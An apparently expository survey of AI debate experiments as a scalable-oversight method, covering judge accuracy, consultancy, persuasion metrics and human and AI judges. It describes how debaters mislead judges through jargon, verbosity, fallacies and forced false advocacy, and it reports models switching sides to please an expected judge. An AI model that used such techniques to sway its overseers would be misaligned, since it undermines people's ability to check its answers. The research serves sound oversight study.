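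*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists three reasons Michael and colleagues gave for finding a benefit from debate when Parrish and colleagues didn't. The judge in Michael and colleagues' experiment decided when to end the debate, could ask questions, and couldn't read the story at all. The two experiments differed in all three ways at once, so we can't tell from them how much each difference contributed. Hiding the story probably mattered most, because it made the debaters the judge's only source of evidence.

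That also limits the result's usefulness, since it takes little skill to understand that a conversation happened at dinner rather than on a hike.

### When everyone sees the same material

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions, sampling 128 from each, to find out whether it also helps when the judge can see everything the debaters can. In three of the sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, everyone had the same material. Five of these covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and the sixth combined text and images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of different strengths took turns as judge.

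| Judge | Debate against direct answering, article hidden | Debate against direct answering, text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

When the judges couldn't see the article, debate helped all but the weakest of the four. But all four did better than they had with debate when they were given the article and answered alone. If the judge can have the source, providing it works better than having two stronger models argue about it.

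Debate's advantage mostly disappeared when no article was hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. One of the two gained a little from debate, and the other showed no clear gain. On the questions with images, the results for debate and direct answering were also too close to tell apart.

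One possible explanation is that developers train models to answer questions and rarely to judge debates, so a model judge is better at answering directly. Kenton and colleagues suggest training models to judge. Another possible explanation is that the arguments contained little the judge could use. A judge that can't do the mathematics may also be unable to tell which of two confidently presented calculations is wrong, while a judge as strong as the debaters could have done the calculation without them.

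### Why consultancy is easy to beat

Debate beat consultancy on the text questions, with and without a hidden article, and consultancy also did worst on the questions with images. These results are less impressive than they sound, because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of what a consultant argues for, true or false. If the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, the judge will be right on exactly half of the questions. Now suppose the consultant chooses its own answer and is correct 84% of the time, as Gemini 1.5 Pro was on the text questions with nothing hidden. The judge is then right about 77% of the time because the consultant argues for the correct answer more often, even though the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

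*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to ordinary use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. The comparison is apt, except that a consultant, unlike an ordinary assistant, is told to argue for a wrong answer half the time. Forced lying suits a worst-case test, but it greatly overstates what a user would lose by not having a debate.

Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would give if asked directly. They compared it with open debate, in which a second debater opposes that answer. Judges in open consultancy were about equally likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they rejected many more of the model's wrong answers, but also more of its correct ones.

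Suppose the gullible judge now also hears from an opponent, and accepts 80% of the model's correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The judge's overall accuracy falls slightly, from 77% to about 75%, because the model was usually right. But the judge now catches half of the model's mistakes instead of a tenth.

In the experiment, open debate was less accurate overall than open consultancy on questions with a hidden article. On the other questions, debate was about as accurate as consultancy with the strongest judge and less accurate with weaker ones. Someone who only wants as many correct answers as possible from a fairly reliable model might do better to believe the model. A developer who uses verdicts to train a model has more reason to prefer debate, because the training rewards every mistake the judge accepts.

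### A critic for programs and puzzles

The most detailed evidence on debates with nothing hidden comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal published in May 2026. In their experiments, one model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A critic, played by the same model, decided whether it agreed and argued accordingly, so neither side had to defend an assigned answer. A weaker judge read the problem, the solution and the exchange, then ruled on whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the same proposer argued without a critic.

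They used 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. A program can check the answers to both.

They reported macro-F1 instead of accuracy because accuracy overrates a judge who approves almost everything. In a hypothetical example, two judges each rule on 100 solutions, 70 of which are correct.

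| | Judge who approves everything | Selective judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted, of 70 | 70 | 50 |
| Wrong solutions rejected, of 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| F1 for correct solutions | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| F1 for wrong solutions | 0 | 0.57 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The F1 score measures how well a judge picks out one kind of solution:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

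For wrong solutions, a hit is a wrong solution rejected, a false alarm is a correct one rejected, and a miss is a wrong one accepted. The selective judge has 20 hits, 20 false alarms and 10 misses, so the score is 40/70, or 0.57. Macro-F1 averages the scores for correct and wrong solutions, giving the 30 wrong solutions as much weight as the 70 correct ones. This makes sense if the main worry is that the judge will accept wrong solutions.

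The experiment paired debaters and judges from several developers. The last column gives the change in macro-F1 from open consultancy to debate, in hundredths.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |
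| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |

Debate clearly helped in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. A simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain for the largest Qwen model from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because consultancy improved while debate stayed about the same. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the safer figure, so they give the range as 7 to 16 points. They didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt.

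Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. On the programming problems, the critic could name an input on which the program would fail. The judge could work through that input but hadn't thought of it, so the critic helped in the same way Bob did with entry 700. When the experimenters added a second consultant for the largest Qwen model, the judge got more advocacy but still did worse than with a critic.

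A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the study, objected that F1 can rise without any improvement in judgement. Suppose half of the solutions are correct and the judge guesses at random. The judge's macro-F1 is about 0.40 if it guesses "correct" 90% of the time, and 0.50 if it does so half the time. The judge could therefore gain about ten points just by guessing "incorrect" more often.

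The objection is right about the measure, but it doesn't fit the results. A judge who was guessing and became more suspicious would reject many more correct solutions. In the three successful pairings, the share of correct solutions rejected stayed roughly flat, so the judges had become better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

### What the critic knew and what the judge did with it

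Elasky and colleagues propose that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims.

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic's decisions to agree or disagree matched the truth better than those of a judge who saw only the problem and the solution. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the critic paired with the smallest Qwen judge was only 0.7 points better.

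Every debater was better at checking solutions than at solving problems. Models that solved 60 to 74% of problems alone classified 76 to 91% of solutions correctly. But this advantage isn't enough to make a model a useful critic, because both the critic and the judge had it in the two failed pairings.

The researchers reviewed samples of the judges' written reasons for signs that they had checked the critic's claims, such as the judge's own derivation. In the successful pairings, judges had done some checking in 91 to 100% of their correct verdicts after a full debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but only 31% after a debate. For the smallest Qwen judge, the figure fell from 67% to 53%. These two judges treated the critic's objection as one more opinion to summarize, and might never have tried an input that broke the program even if the critic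 had given them one.

Elasky and colleagues caution that this is still a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so we can't tell from the experiment whether one condition would have been enough. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, and something else about strong models may explain the difference in results. Their paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, recommends measuring the critic's advantage and the judge's checking before using debate on a new kind of task. That is sensible even if the hypothesis proves incomplete, because a critic that knows no more than the judge has little to offer.

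In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's, so the judge had gained nearly all of the critic's ability and added little to it. Anyone who trusted the critic could have used its decision directly. A judge is useful when the critic might be dishonest, and this experiment barely tested that, because the critic was free to argue for its own answer. The commenter on LessWrong similarly complained that the setup sounded like a "scaffolded grader", meaning a marking system with extra steps, rather than an adversarial debate. Michael and colleagues' experiment was a better test of dishonesty because someone always argued for the wrong answer, but its judge needed only to be shown the right lines of the story.

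### One good objection or a long exchange

Elasky and colleagues also tested a shorter debate, in which the judge saw the solution and the critic's opening statement but no rebuttals. In the three pairings where debate helped, macro-F1 didn't measurably change, and the judge reached the same verdict with the short and full versions in 94 to 99% of cases. In the other two pairings, neither version helped. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three.

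This fits poorly with the theory behind debate, in which a long exchange narrows a dispute until the judge can settle it. It is less surprising for these tasks, because once the critic has named an input that breaks a program, the judge can run the program on it, and further speeches don't change what the program does.

Longer exchanges may help more when a debater can hide something in the first speech. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, a quarter of the mistaken verdicts came from judges who had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other's evidence. Another 8% came from judges who stopped immediately after changing their minds. Elasky and colleagues also limit their finding to verdicts on finished solutions. Their experiment didn't cover training the debaters, where rebuttals might still be useful. For just checking a program, one independent critique takes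 fewer resources and seems to work about as well.

### How large the gap can be

Debate needs debaters who know more than the judge, but a judge can also be too weak to benefit. As a judge, Gemma 7B gained nothing from debate even when the debaters had an article that it couldn't see.

A less adversarial format may suit weaker judges better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* compares debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step before the judge decides. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the models, this procedure beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but did worse by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones. The proposed explanation is that a weak judge finds it easier to check an agreed line of reasoning than to decide between two sophisticated opponents, whereas a stronger judge can learn from the conflict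 itself. However, two models looking for agreement have less reason to expose a mistake they both make.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly oversight fails as the capability gap grows between the overseer and the model it oversees. They measured capability with Elo ratings, which are used in chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points. They then modelled a chain in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Adding steps makes each gap smaller but gives the process more chances to fail. For example, if each of three steps works 90% of the time and failures are independent, all three work only 73% of the time.

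With a total gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, debate had an estimated success rate of 51.7%, compared with 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10.0% for finding backdoors planted in code, and 9.4% for a wargame. Even debate, the best of the four methods, would therefore fail nearly half the time. All four rates fell further when the system under oversight was stronger. The estimates come from a model fitted to these particular games, so they are better evidence of that trend than of how often oversight would succeed with any real system.

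## When persuasive arguments make answers more accurate, and when they do not

Persuasive debaters make a judge's verdicts more accurate only if their persuasiveness depends on having the right answer. When a debater knows more than the judge, some ways of convincing the judge are effective mainly if the debater is right, such as quoting evidence the judge can check. Other ways are nearly as effective for a false answer.

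Let a be the rise, in percentage points, in the share of verdicts a speaker wins by using a technique when the speaker's answer is right, and let b be the rise when it is wrong. A speaker who is right half the time gains (a + b)/2 on average, which is the technique's persuasive strength. If both debaters use the technique, the truthful one gains a and the other takes back b, so the judge's accuracy changes by a − b, provided the two effects add up.

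The figures below are invented. They describe debates in which the judge would otherwise be right 60% of the time.

| | Jargon | Checkable quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise when the speaker is right (a) | 8 | 15 |
| Rise when the speaker is wrong (b) | 8 | 3 |
| Persuasive strength, (a + b)/2 | 8 | 9 |
| Accuracy if only the truthful side uses it | 68% | 75% |
| Accuracy if only the other side uses it | 52% | 57% |
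| Accuracy if both sides use it | 60% | 72% |

Jargon and quotation are almost equally persuasive, but quotation raises accuracy by 12 points, while jargon does not change it. A technique can also make verdicts less accurate. For example, if quoting a passage out of context added 2 points for a truthful debater, who rarely needs to do it, and 10 for a liar, accuracy would fall by 8 points when both sides did it.

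Win rates don't show this difference, so a developer who rewarded debaters for winning would reward jargon nearly as much as quotation. This affects what models learn in training (see "Training models to debate").

Adding the effects is a simplification. A judge who is already right 95% of the time can't gain 12 points, and a good quotation may lead the judge to ignore the other side's jargon. Both numbers also depend on the format, because an opponent in a debate may expose a trick that would succeed in consultancy.

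### The same model arguing both ways

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a closely related measure, the agent score difference (ASD). The same model argues for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in another, and the measure compares how far the judge believes it each time:

ASD = log p⊤ − log p⊥

Here p⊤ is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the model argues for it, and p⊥ is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the model argues for that one. The two can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate runs. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29.

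A judge who believes everything, like the gullible judge described earlier, can be right most of the time if the model usually picks the correct answer. When Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend, it picked the correct one on more than 90% of school mathematics problems. A judge who believes everything still has an ASD of 0, since both probabilities are 1.

Their experiment replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which measure squared error. The formula then simplifies to 2(p⊤ − p⊥), so a technique that raises p⊤ by a and p⊥ by b raises the score by 2(a − b). With the invented figures above, jargon would raise p⊤ from 0.8 to 0.88 and p⊥ from 0.6 to 0.68, leaving the score at 0.4. Quotation would raise them to 0.95 and 0.63, for a score of 0.64.

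Sudhir and colleagues tested this on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Out of a maximum score of 2, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format, and direct answering scored 1.24. A single argument that the judge read without asking questions scored 1.23, while consultancy, in which the judge could ask questions, scored 0.28 to 0.37. They conclude that talking to the model made the judge easier to manipulate. However, the consultants also had different instructions, so the questions may not be the only cause of the low scores.

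### Selecting the speeches most likely to win

The best evidence that persuasiveness can help comes from Khan and colleagues, whose debates included the one about Teena. They made debaters more persuasive with best-of-N sampling, in which the debater writes N versions of a speech and a second model picks the one it rates most likely to convince the judge. The second model isn't given the story or the correct answer, so it selects only for persuasiveness. In some setups, a model also criticized a draft and the debater revised it.

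They built 20 debaters from four language models and had them compete on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge read each debate twice, with the order of the debaters swapped, because model judges tended to favor one position. Each debater received two Elo ratings, one for defending correct answers (C) and one for defending incorrect answers (I). When a debater faces a copy of itself, the ratings predict this accuracy for the judge:

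accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(C − I)/400))

A 100-point gap between the two ratings gives 64% accuracy, and a 200-point gap gives 76%. Raising both ratings by 50 points makes the debater more persuasive without changing accuracy, as a technique with equal a and b would.

In the tournament, the gap was larger for the more persuasive debaters. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher overall ratings. The result also held with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 as judges.

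With the strongest debaters, which used GPT-4-Turbo and chose each speech from 16 versions, they found these accuracies:

| Judge | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model that could read the story reached 92.5% accuracy. The human figures come from 21 people who had passed a training phase. Debate helped them, but we can't conclude from these figures that people became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because Khan and colleagues tested that relationship only with model judges.

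It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from persuasion itself. The best predictor of a debater's rating was which language model it used, and a better model is probably better at reading the story and finding the right passage, as well as at writing a convincing speech. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges had got wrong and found that the most common cause was a weak case from the truthful debater, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. A debater that chose better quotations would win more often and also make the judge more accurate.

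### Why persuasive consultants made judges worse

The same selection had the opposite effect in consultancy, where judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. In terms of a and b, picking the most convincing of several speeches helped truthful speakers more than untruthful ones in debate, but less in consultancy.

Khan and colleagues suggest that the models had more room to improve when arguing for wrong answers. Their developers had trained them on human feedback to be helpful and honest, so they already argued well for correct answers and poorly for wrong ones. Selecting among several speeches made it possible to find deceptive arguments the models wouldn't normally have used.

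This should also happen in debates, but the opponent can respond, as Debater A did in the Teena debate by pointing out that B's quotation came from dinner. The opponent therefore lowers b for misleading evidence more than a for good evidence, because there is less to say against good evidence.

The quotation tool helped too. Without it, as Khan and colleagues note, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right, and the judge couldn't check. Their results therefore apply to debates in which the judge lacks a text, the debaters can prove what it says, and the text favors one answer. The results don't show that persuasiveness would help if the debaters relied on knowledge that nobody could quote. They also don't show what would happen with a model that was good at lying, since the models tested had received training that encourages honesty.

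Fleming's *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* repeated part of the experiment using Khan and colleagues' code, at a cost of about $60. GPT-4 Turbo played every role and answered 40 questions in each format. Without help, the judge was right 40% of the time. Debate raised this to 82.5%, close to the 85% the judge reached when it read the story.

In the consultancy results, an unopposed argument's success depended only weakly on whether it was true. Consultants convinced the judge 97.5% of the time when they were right and 67.5% of the time when they were wrong, a difference of 30 points. In debate, the truthful side won 82.5% of verdicts and the other side 17.5%, a difference of 65 points. With only 40 questions, these figures could easily be off by ten points or more, but the difference between debate and direct answering is too large for that to matter.

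Fleming didn't select speeches for persuasiveness, so the replication supports the claim that debate helps when the text is hidden, but doesn't test whether more persuasive debaters help more. It suggests that most of the benefit may not depend on selecting persuasive speeches.

The trial by Sudhir and colleagues tests the link with persuasiveness using five debaters: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. In debates, models with higher average scores also had a larger agent score difference, but there was no clear trend in consultancy. The link also appeared when the judge read one unopposed argument and asked no questions, so having an opponent can't be the whole explanation.

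Part of the link also comes from how they calculated the average. It gives more weight to whichever side the model scores better on, so a model with a large difference between the two sides gets a higher average for that reason alone. The trial had five debaters and one judge, so it adds little to Khan and colleagues' evidence.

### Defending what the model believes

These experiments treat a debater as lying whenever it defends a wrong answer, but the model may believe that answer is right. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore looked at whether models argue better for positions they believe.

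The researchers used questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked each model every question five times and treated its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped those on which any model's answer changed, which left 145 of the original 300. Four models debated these questions: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge.

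All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own position than when they argued against it. They were also more persuasive as consultants when they argued for their own position. If models' own positions are mostly true, this would give the truthful side an advantage in debate.

Speeches that models gave against their own positions did worse in debates but looked better when judged on their own. Carro and colleagues took pairs of speeches by the same model on the same question, one for its own position and one against, and asked a version of GPT-5 to compare them without telling it which was which. GPT-5 found the speeches against the model's own position clearer and more relevant. These speeches also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more. Carro and colleagues point out that lying takes people more effort and often leads to longer, more elaborate stories,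 but they don't know whether anything similar happens in language models.

The judge's own opinions could explain part of the advantage. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the same position on a question however often the debate was repeated and whoever argued for it, with average agreement of about 85% in debates. If the debaters shared its opinions, a model that argued for its own position was usually also arguing for the judge's. ("How human and AI judges reach a verdict" returns to judges' prior beliefs.)

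Before some debates, Carro and colleagues let a model choose its side after reading a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with it. Models often switched to the side the judge was likely to prefer, but rarely switched without a description. A debater that can choose its side may therefore argue for the answer the judge is most likely to accept instead of the one it believes.

The study's questions had no correct answers, so it could not test whether sincerity makes verdicts more accurate. Even if sincere arguments are more persuasive, they improve accuracy only when the model's belief is true, because a model defending an honest mistake would have the same advantage.

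### Four techniques in detective stories

The strongest evidence against relying on persuasion comes from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 369 people each read one debate between two models about a short detective story, then chose the suspect they thought was guilty. They received a small bonus for being right. One model accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the original story had believed guilty. The models could interpret the facts of the story but not invent any.

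Liu and colleagues started with one plain debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to use one of four techniques, and left the other side's speeches unchanged. They made two versions for each technique and side, which gave 64 rewritten debates, or 68 with the originals.

| Technique | What the debater did | Readers | Shift toward that side |
|---|---|---|---|
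| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early fact as the standard for everything else | 74 | 9.2 points |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as judging a person's character from one incident | 76 | 7.1 points |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or technical language | 75 | 7.2 points |
| Verbosity | Added another reason, with supporting facts | 72 | 11.1 points |

Taken together, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. To calculate this, Liu and colleagues called the debater who spoke first side A and fitted the equation

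logit P(A) = α + βX

P(A) is the probability that a reader chooses side A, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. X is 1 if side A uses a technique, −1 if side B does, and 0 in the plain debates. They estimated α at 0.448 and β at 0.366. The shift is then

Δ = ½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

where σ turns the logarithm of the odds back into a probability. The equation predicts that 69.3% of readers choose side A when A uses a technique and 52.0% when B does. Moving the technique from one side to the other makes a difference of about 17 points, so its effect for one side is half of that.

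None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect on its own. Fewer than 80 people read debates with any one technique, so the margins of error were wide. For verbosity, the interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3 points. There was also no evidence that the techniques' effects differed. The experiment therefore shows that the techniques worked as a group, but not whether jargon alone would have worked or which technique is the most dangerous.

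### What the shift means for accuracy

The 8.6 points measure persuasive strength, (a + b)/2. Liu and colleagues applied each technique equally often to the true and false accusations, so the figure averages the two and doesn't show which side benefited more. They also never had both sides use a technique in the same debate.

Their published counts allow a rough estimate, which they don't make. About 51% of readers were right in the plain debates. If the true and false accusers used the techniques in about the same number of readings, the counts imply that about 60% were right when the true accuser used one and about 43% when the false accuser did. That makes a roughly 9 and b roughly 8, much like the jargon in the invented example. If both sides had used these techniques, accuracy might have changed little. But only 72 people read the plain debates, so the true difference between a and b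 could be large in either direction.

The results for readers who noticed a technique fit this estimate. About 30% of those who read a rewritten debate correctly said afterwards which side had argued in a biased way. These readers agreed with that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest, but they were hardly more accurate (52% against 51%). Readers who distrust jargon will reject some right answers as well as wrong ones, so their distrust does little for accuracy unless liars use jargon more often.

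Liu and colleagues deliberately selected debates in which the technique was likely to sway the judge. They showed each rewritten debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict toward the side using the technique and none changed it the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6-point figure therefore overstates the effect of jargon or verbosity in a typical debate. It may better reflect what happens in training, where a developer also keeps whatever sways the judge.

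The design also kept the other side's speeches the same, so no debater could object that a technical phrase meant nothing or that its opponent had misrepresented its argument. It tests whether presentation can sway a reader who hears two sides, but it leaves out one of debate's main defenses, the opponent's chance to respond.

Verbosity is a doubtful case for a different reason. The longer speeches contained more relevant facts, and a reader who gives weight to them isn't necessarily making a mistake.

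When side A used a technique, 67% of readers chose it, compared with 50% when B used one. If the technique consistently helped the side using it, A's share in the plain debates would have fallen between these figures, but it was 71%. The small number of readers may explain this, but it is still a reason to treat the exact size of the effect with caution.

In one story, a diamond necklace disappears at a party. The innocent suspect, a colonel, wears a baggy suit with large pockets. The culprit, Fiona, wears pointed heels that leave dents in the carpet. Among readers who explained their choice, 29 of the 34 who mainly relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Many readers stopped looking once they noticed that the colonel could have hidden the necklace in his pockets. The dents were harder to explain away, so a debater who drew attention to them would have been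 using a technique whose a is much larger than its b.

This difference between rhetoric and evidence largely reconciles Liu and colleagues' findings with Khan and colleagues'. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a debater could become more persuasive by finding a better passage in a text the judge couldn't see, and the truthful debater usually had better passages to find. Liu and colleagues mostly changed how a debater presented facts that both sides already had. Together, the experiments show that persuasiveness can improve verdicts when it comes from better evidence, but that an opposing speaker doesn't automatically cancel the effect of presentation.

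### Persuasion with nobody to object

Current AI systems are very persuasive when they argue alone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a model or a person who argued for it, and rated it again.

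Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved participants' ratings 8.3 points more than a conversation on an unrelated topic. The AI models moved ratings another 4.6 points beyond that, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. Coaching based on the model that had beaten them didn't significantly improve the debaters' results. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised more than three times as much additional money for charity as professional fundraisers.

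The models' advantage seems to come mainly from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups in the first two experiments, more claims were associated with more persuasion.

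Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. These are correlations, because Hackenburg and colleagues didn't vary the accuracy of claims experimentally. They still suggest that people can't reliably filter out false claims that nobody challenges.

None of this shows how a debate would turn out. The policy positions had no correct answer, so the experiments can't measure a or b, only how far a speaker moved people. Each participant also heard only one side, so the results don't show whether two equally persuasive models would cancel out each other's effect or the one with the better evidence would win. When both debaters are models, it matters little to a judge that models are more persuasive than people, but it does matter whether the same model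 is more persuasive when it is right than when it is wrong.

The models' effect on participants' attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later. This offers little protection in a debate, because the judge gives a verdict straight away.

The finding about quantity is more useful for designing debates. Opponents can reduce the benefit of a false claim only if they have room to answer it. In Khan and colleagues' debates, each debater had 450 words over three rounds, so answering 37 claims would leave about 12 words for each. Giving both debaters the same tight word limit removes the advantage of volume and makes them choose the few claims worth making.

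## How human and AI judges reach a verdict

Even when a word limit constrains the debaters, judges can reach different verdicts on the same debate because they read it differently. One judge may already believe the false answer, another may skim, and a third may favor whoever speaks first.

Most experiments try to keep judges' existing opinions from affecting the verdict, for example by using stories the judges have never read. In a 2026 study, Carro and colleagues measured those opinions instead. They asked each of their judges, 507 people and eight language models, for an answer before and after the debate.

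### Who switched sides

The debates covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror molecules and lab-grown embryo models. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or haven't managed to build aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it paid for exploratory research and gave up on the idea. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

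Next, participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three rounds and up to 100 words per speech. One copy pointed to Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The other wrote that nobody can ban something that doesn't yet work. Participants then chose between the two specific statements again.

Carro and colleagues kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal. The main result comes from 92 of the 507 participants. Another 80 took part in consultancy with a single copy of the model.

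| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

After a debate, people who started with the wrong answer were about three times as likely to switch as people who started with the right one. Consultancy changed more minds, but about as often from right to wrong as from wrong to right. It also raised people's confidence the most, although their answers were no better.

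The rise to 57.6% is statistically significant, but 39 of the 92 people still answered incorrectly on a question with two possible answers. If all 92 had guessed at random, they would have done at least this well about one time in eleven.

Part of the difference between the formats could also come from where the two groups started. The debate group began below 50%, so it would have improved to about 50% if everyone had guessed again at random, while the consultancy group would have barely changed. The switching rates are better evidence that debate helped, because people guessing at random would have switched about half the time whether their first answer was right or wrong.

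The debate helped people who started with the false general belief most, raising their accuracy from 20% to 44%, though more than half of them were still wrong at the end. Accuracy among people with the true belief rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change is statistically clear on its own.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether readers had changed their view of the topic or only of the statement debated. They gave another 89 people a debate about one detail, then asked about a different detail of the same topic, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the question they had just read about. This could mean that the change of view carried over to other details, but the result is too close to 50% to rule out guessing.

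### When judges already have strong opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong views. They recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 who were skeptical of it, and had them judge 121 claims as true or false. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with access to relevant sources, and the judges could ask questions in each of three rounds.

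| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Both groups started with similar accuracy, since believing that masks work doesn't help anyone judge how cloth masks compare with surgical ones. Debate then raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points.

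Rahman and colleagues emphasize that debate's advantage over consultancy was largest among mainstream judges, at 15.2 points. About half of that comes from the harm consultancy did to this group. Among skeptics, the advantage was 4.7 points, which could be chance. The figures therefore show only that people with mainstream views did worse with a single adviser, not that debate works better for them.

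A consultant that argued for a false answer talked judges out of the right one 51% of the time. When the consultant had the right answer and the judge didn't, the judge switched to it 75% of the time. The consultant was more persuasive when it was right, but a roughly even chance of losing a correct answer is a serious drawback.

Debate was also less likely to correct judges who were more confident in a wrong answer. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, it corrected 62% of those with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those who were at least 70% sure. Carro and colleagues also found that less confident people gained more from debate, but the difference was only about four points and could be due to chance.

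Rahman and colleagues used Brier scores (average squared error) to check how well the judges' final confidence matched their accuracy. Lower is better, and someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25. Judges did only slightly better than that after debates (0.231) and worse after consultancy (0.335).

High confidence after a debate can still help identify the more reliable verdicts. In Carro and colleagues' data, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and kept 28% of the verdicts.

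Each person in Rahman and colleagues' study judged several claims. Its 896 sessions therefore provide less evidence than sessions with 896 different people would, and what a judge learned in one session could affect the next. Carro and colleagues avoided both problems by giving each participant only one debate.

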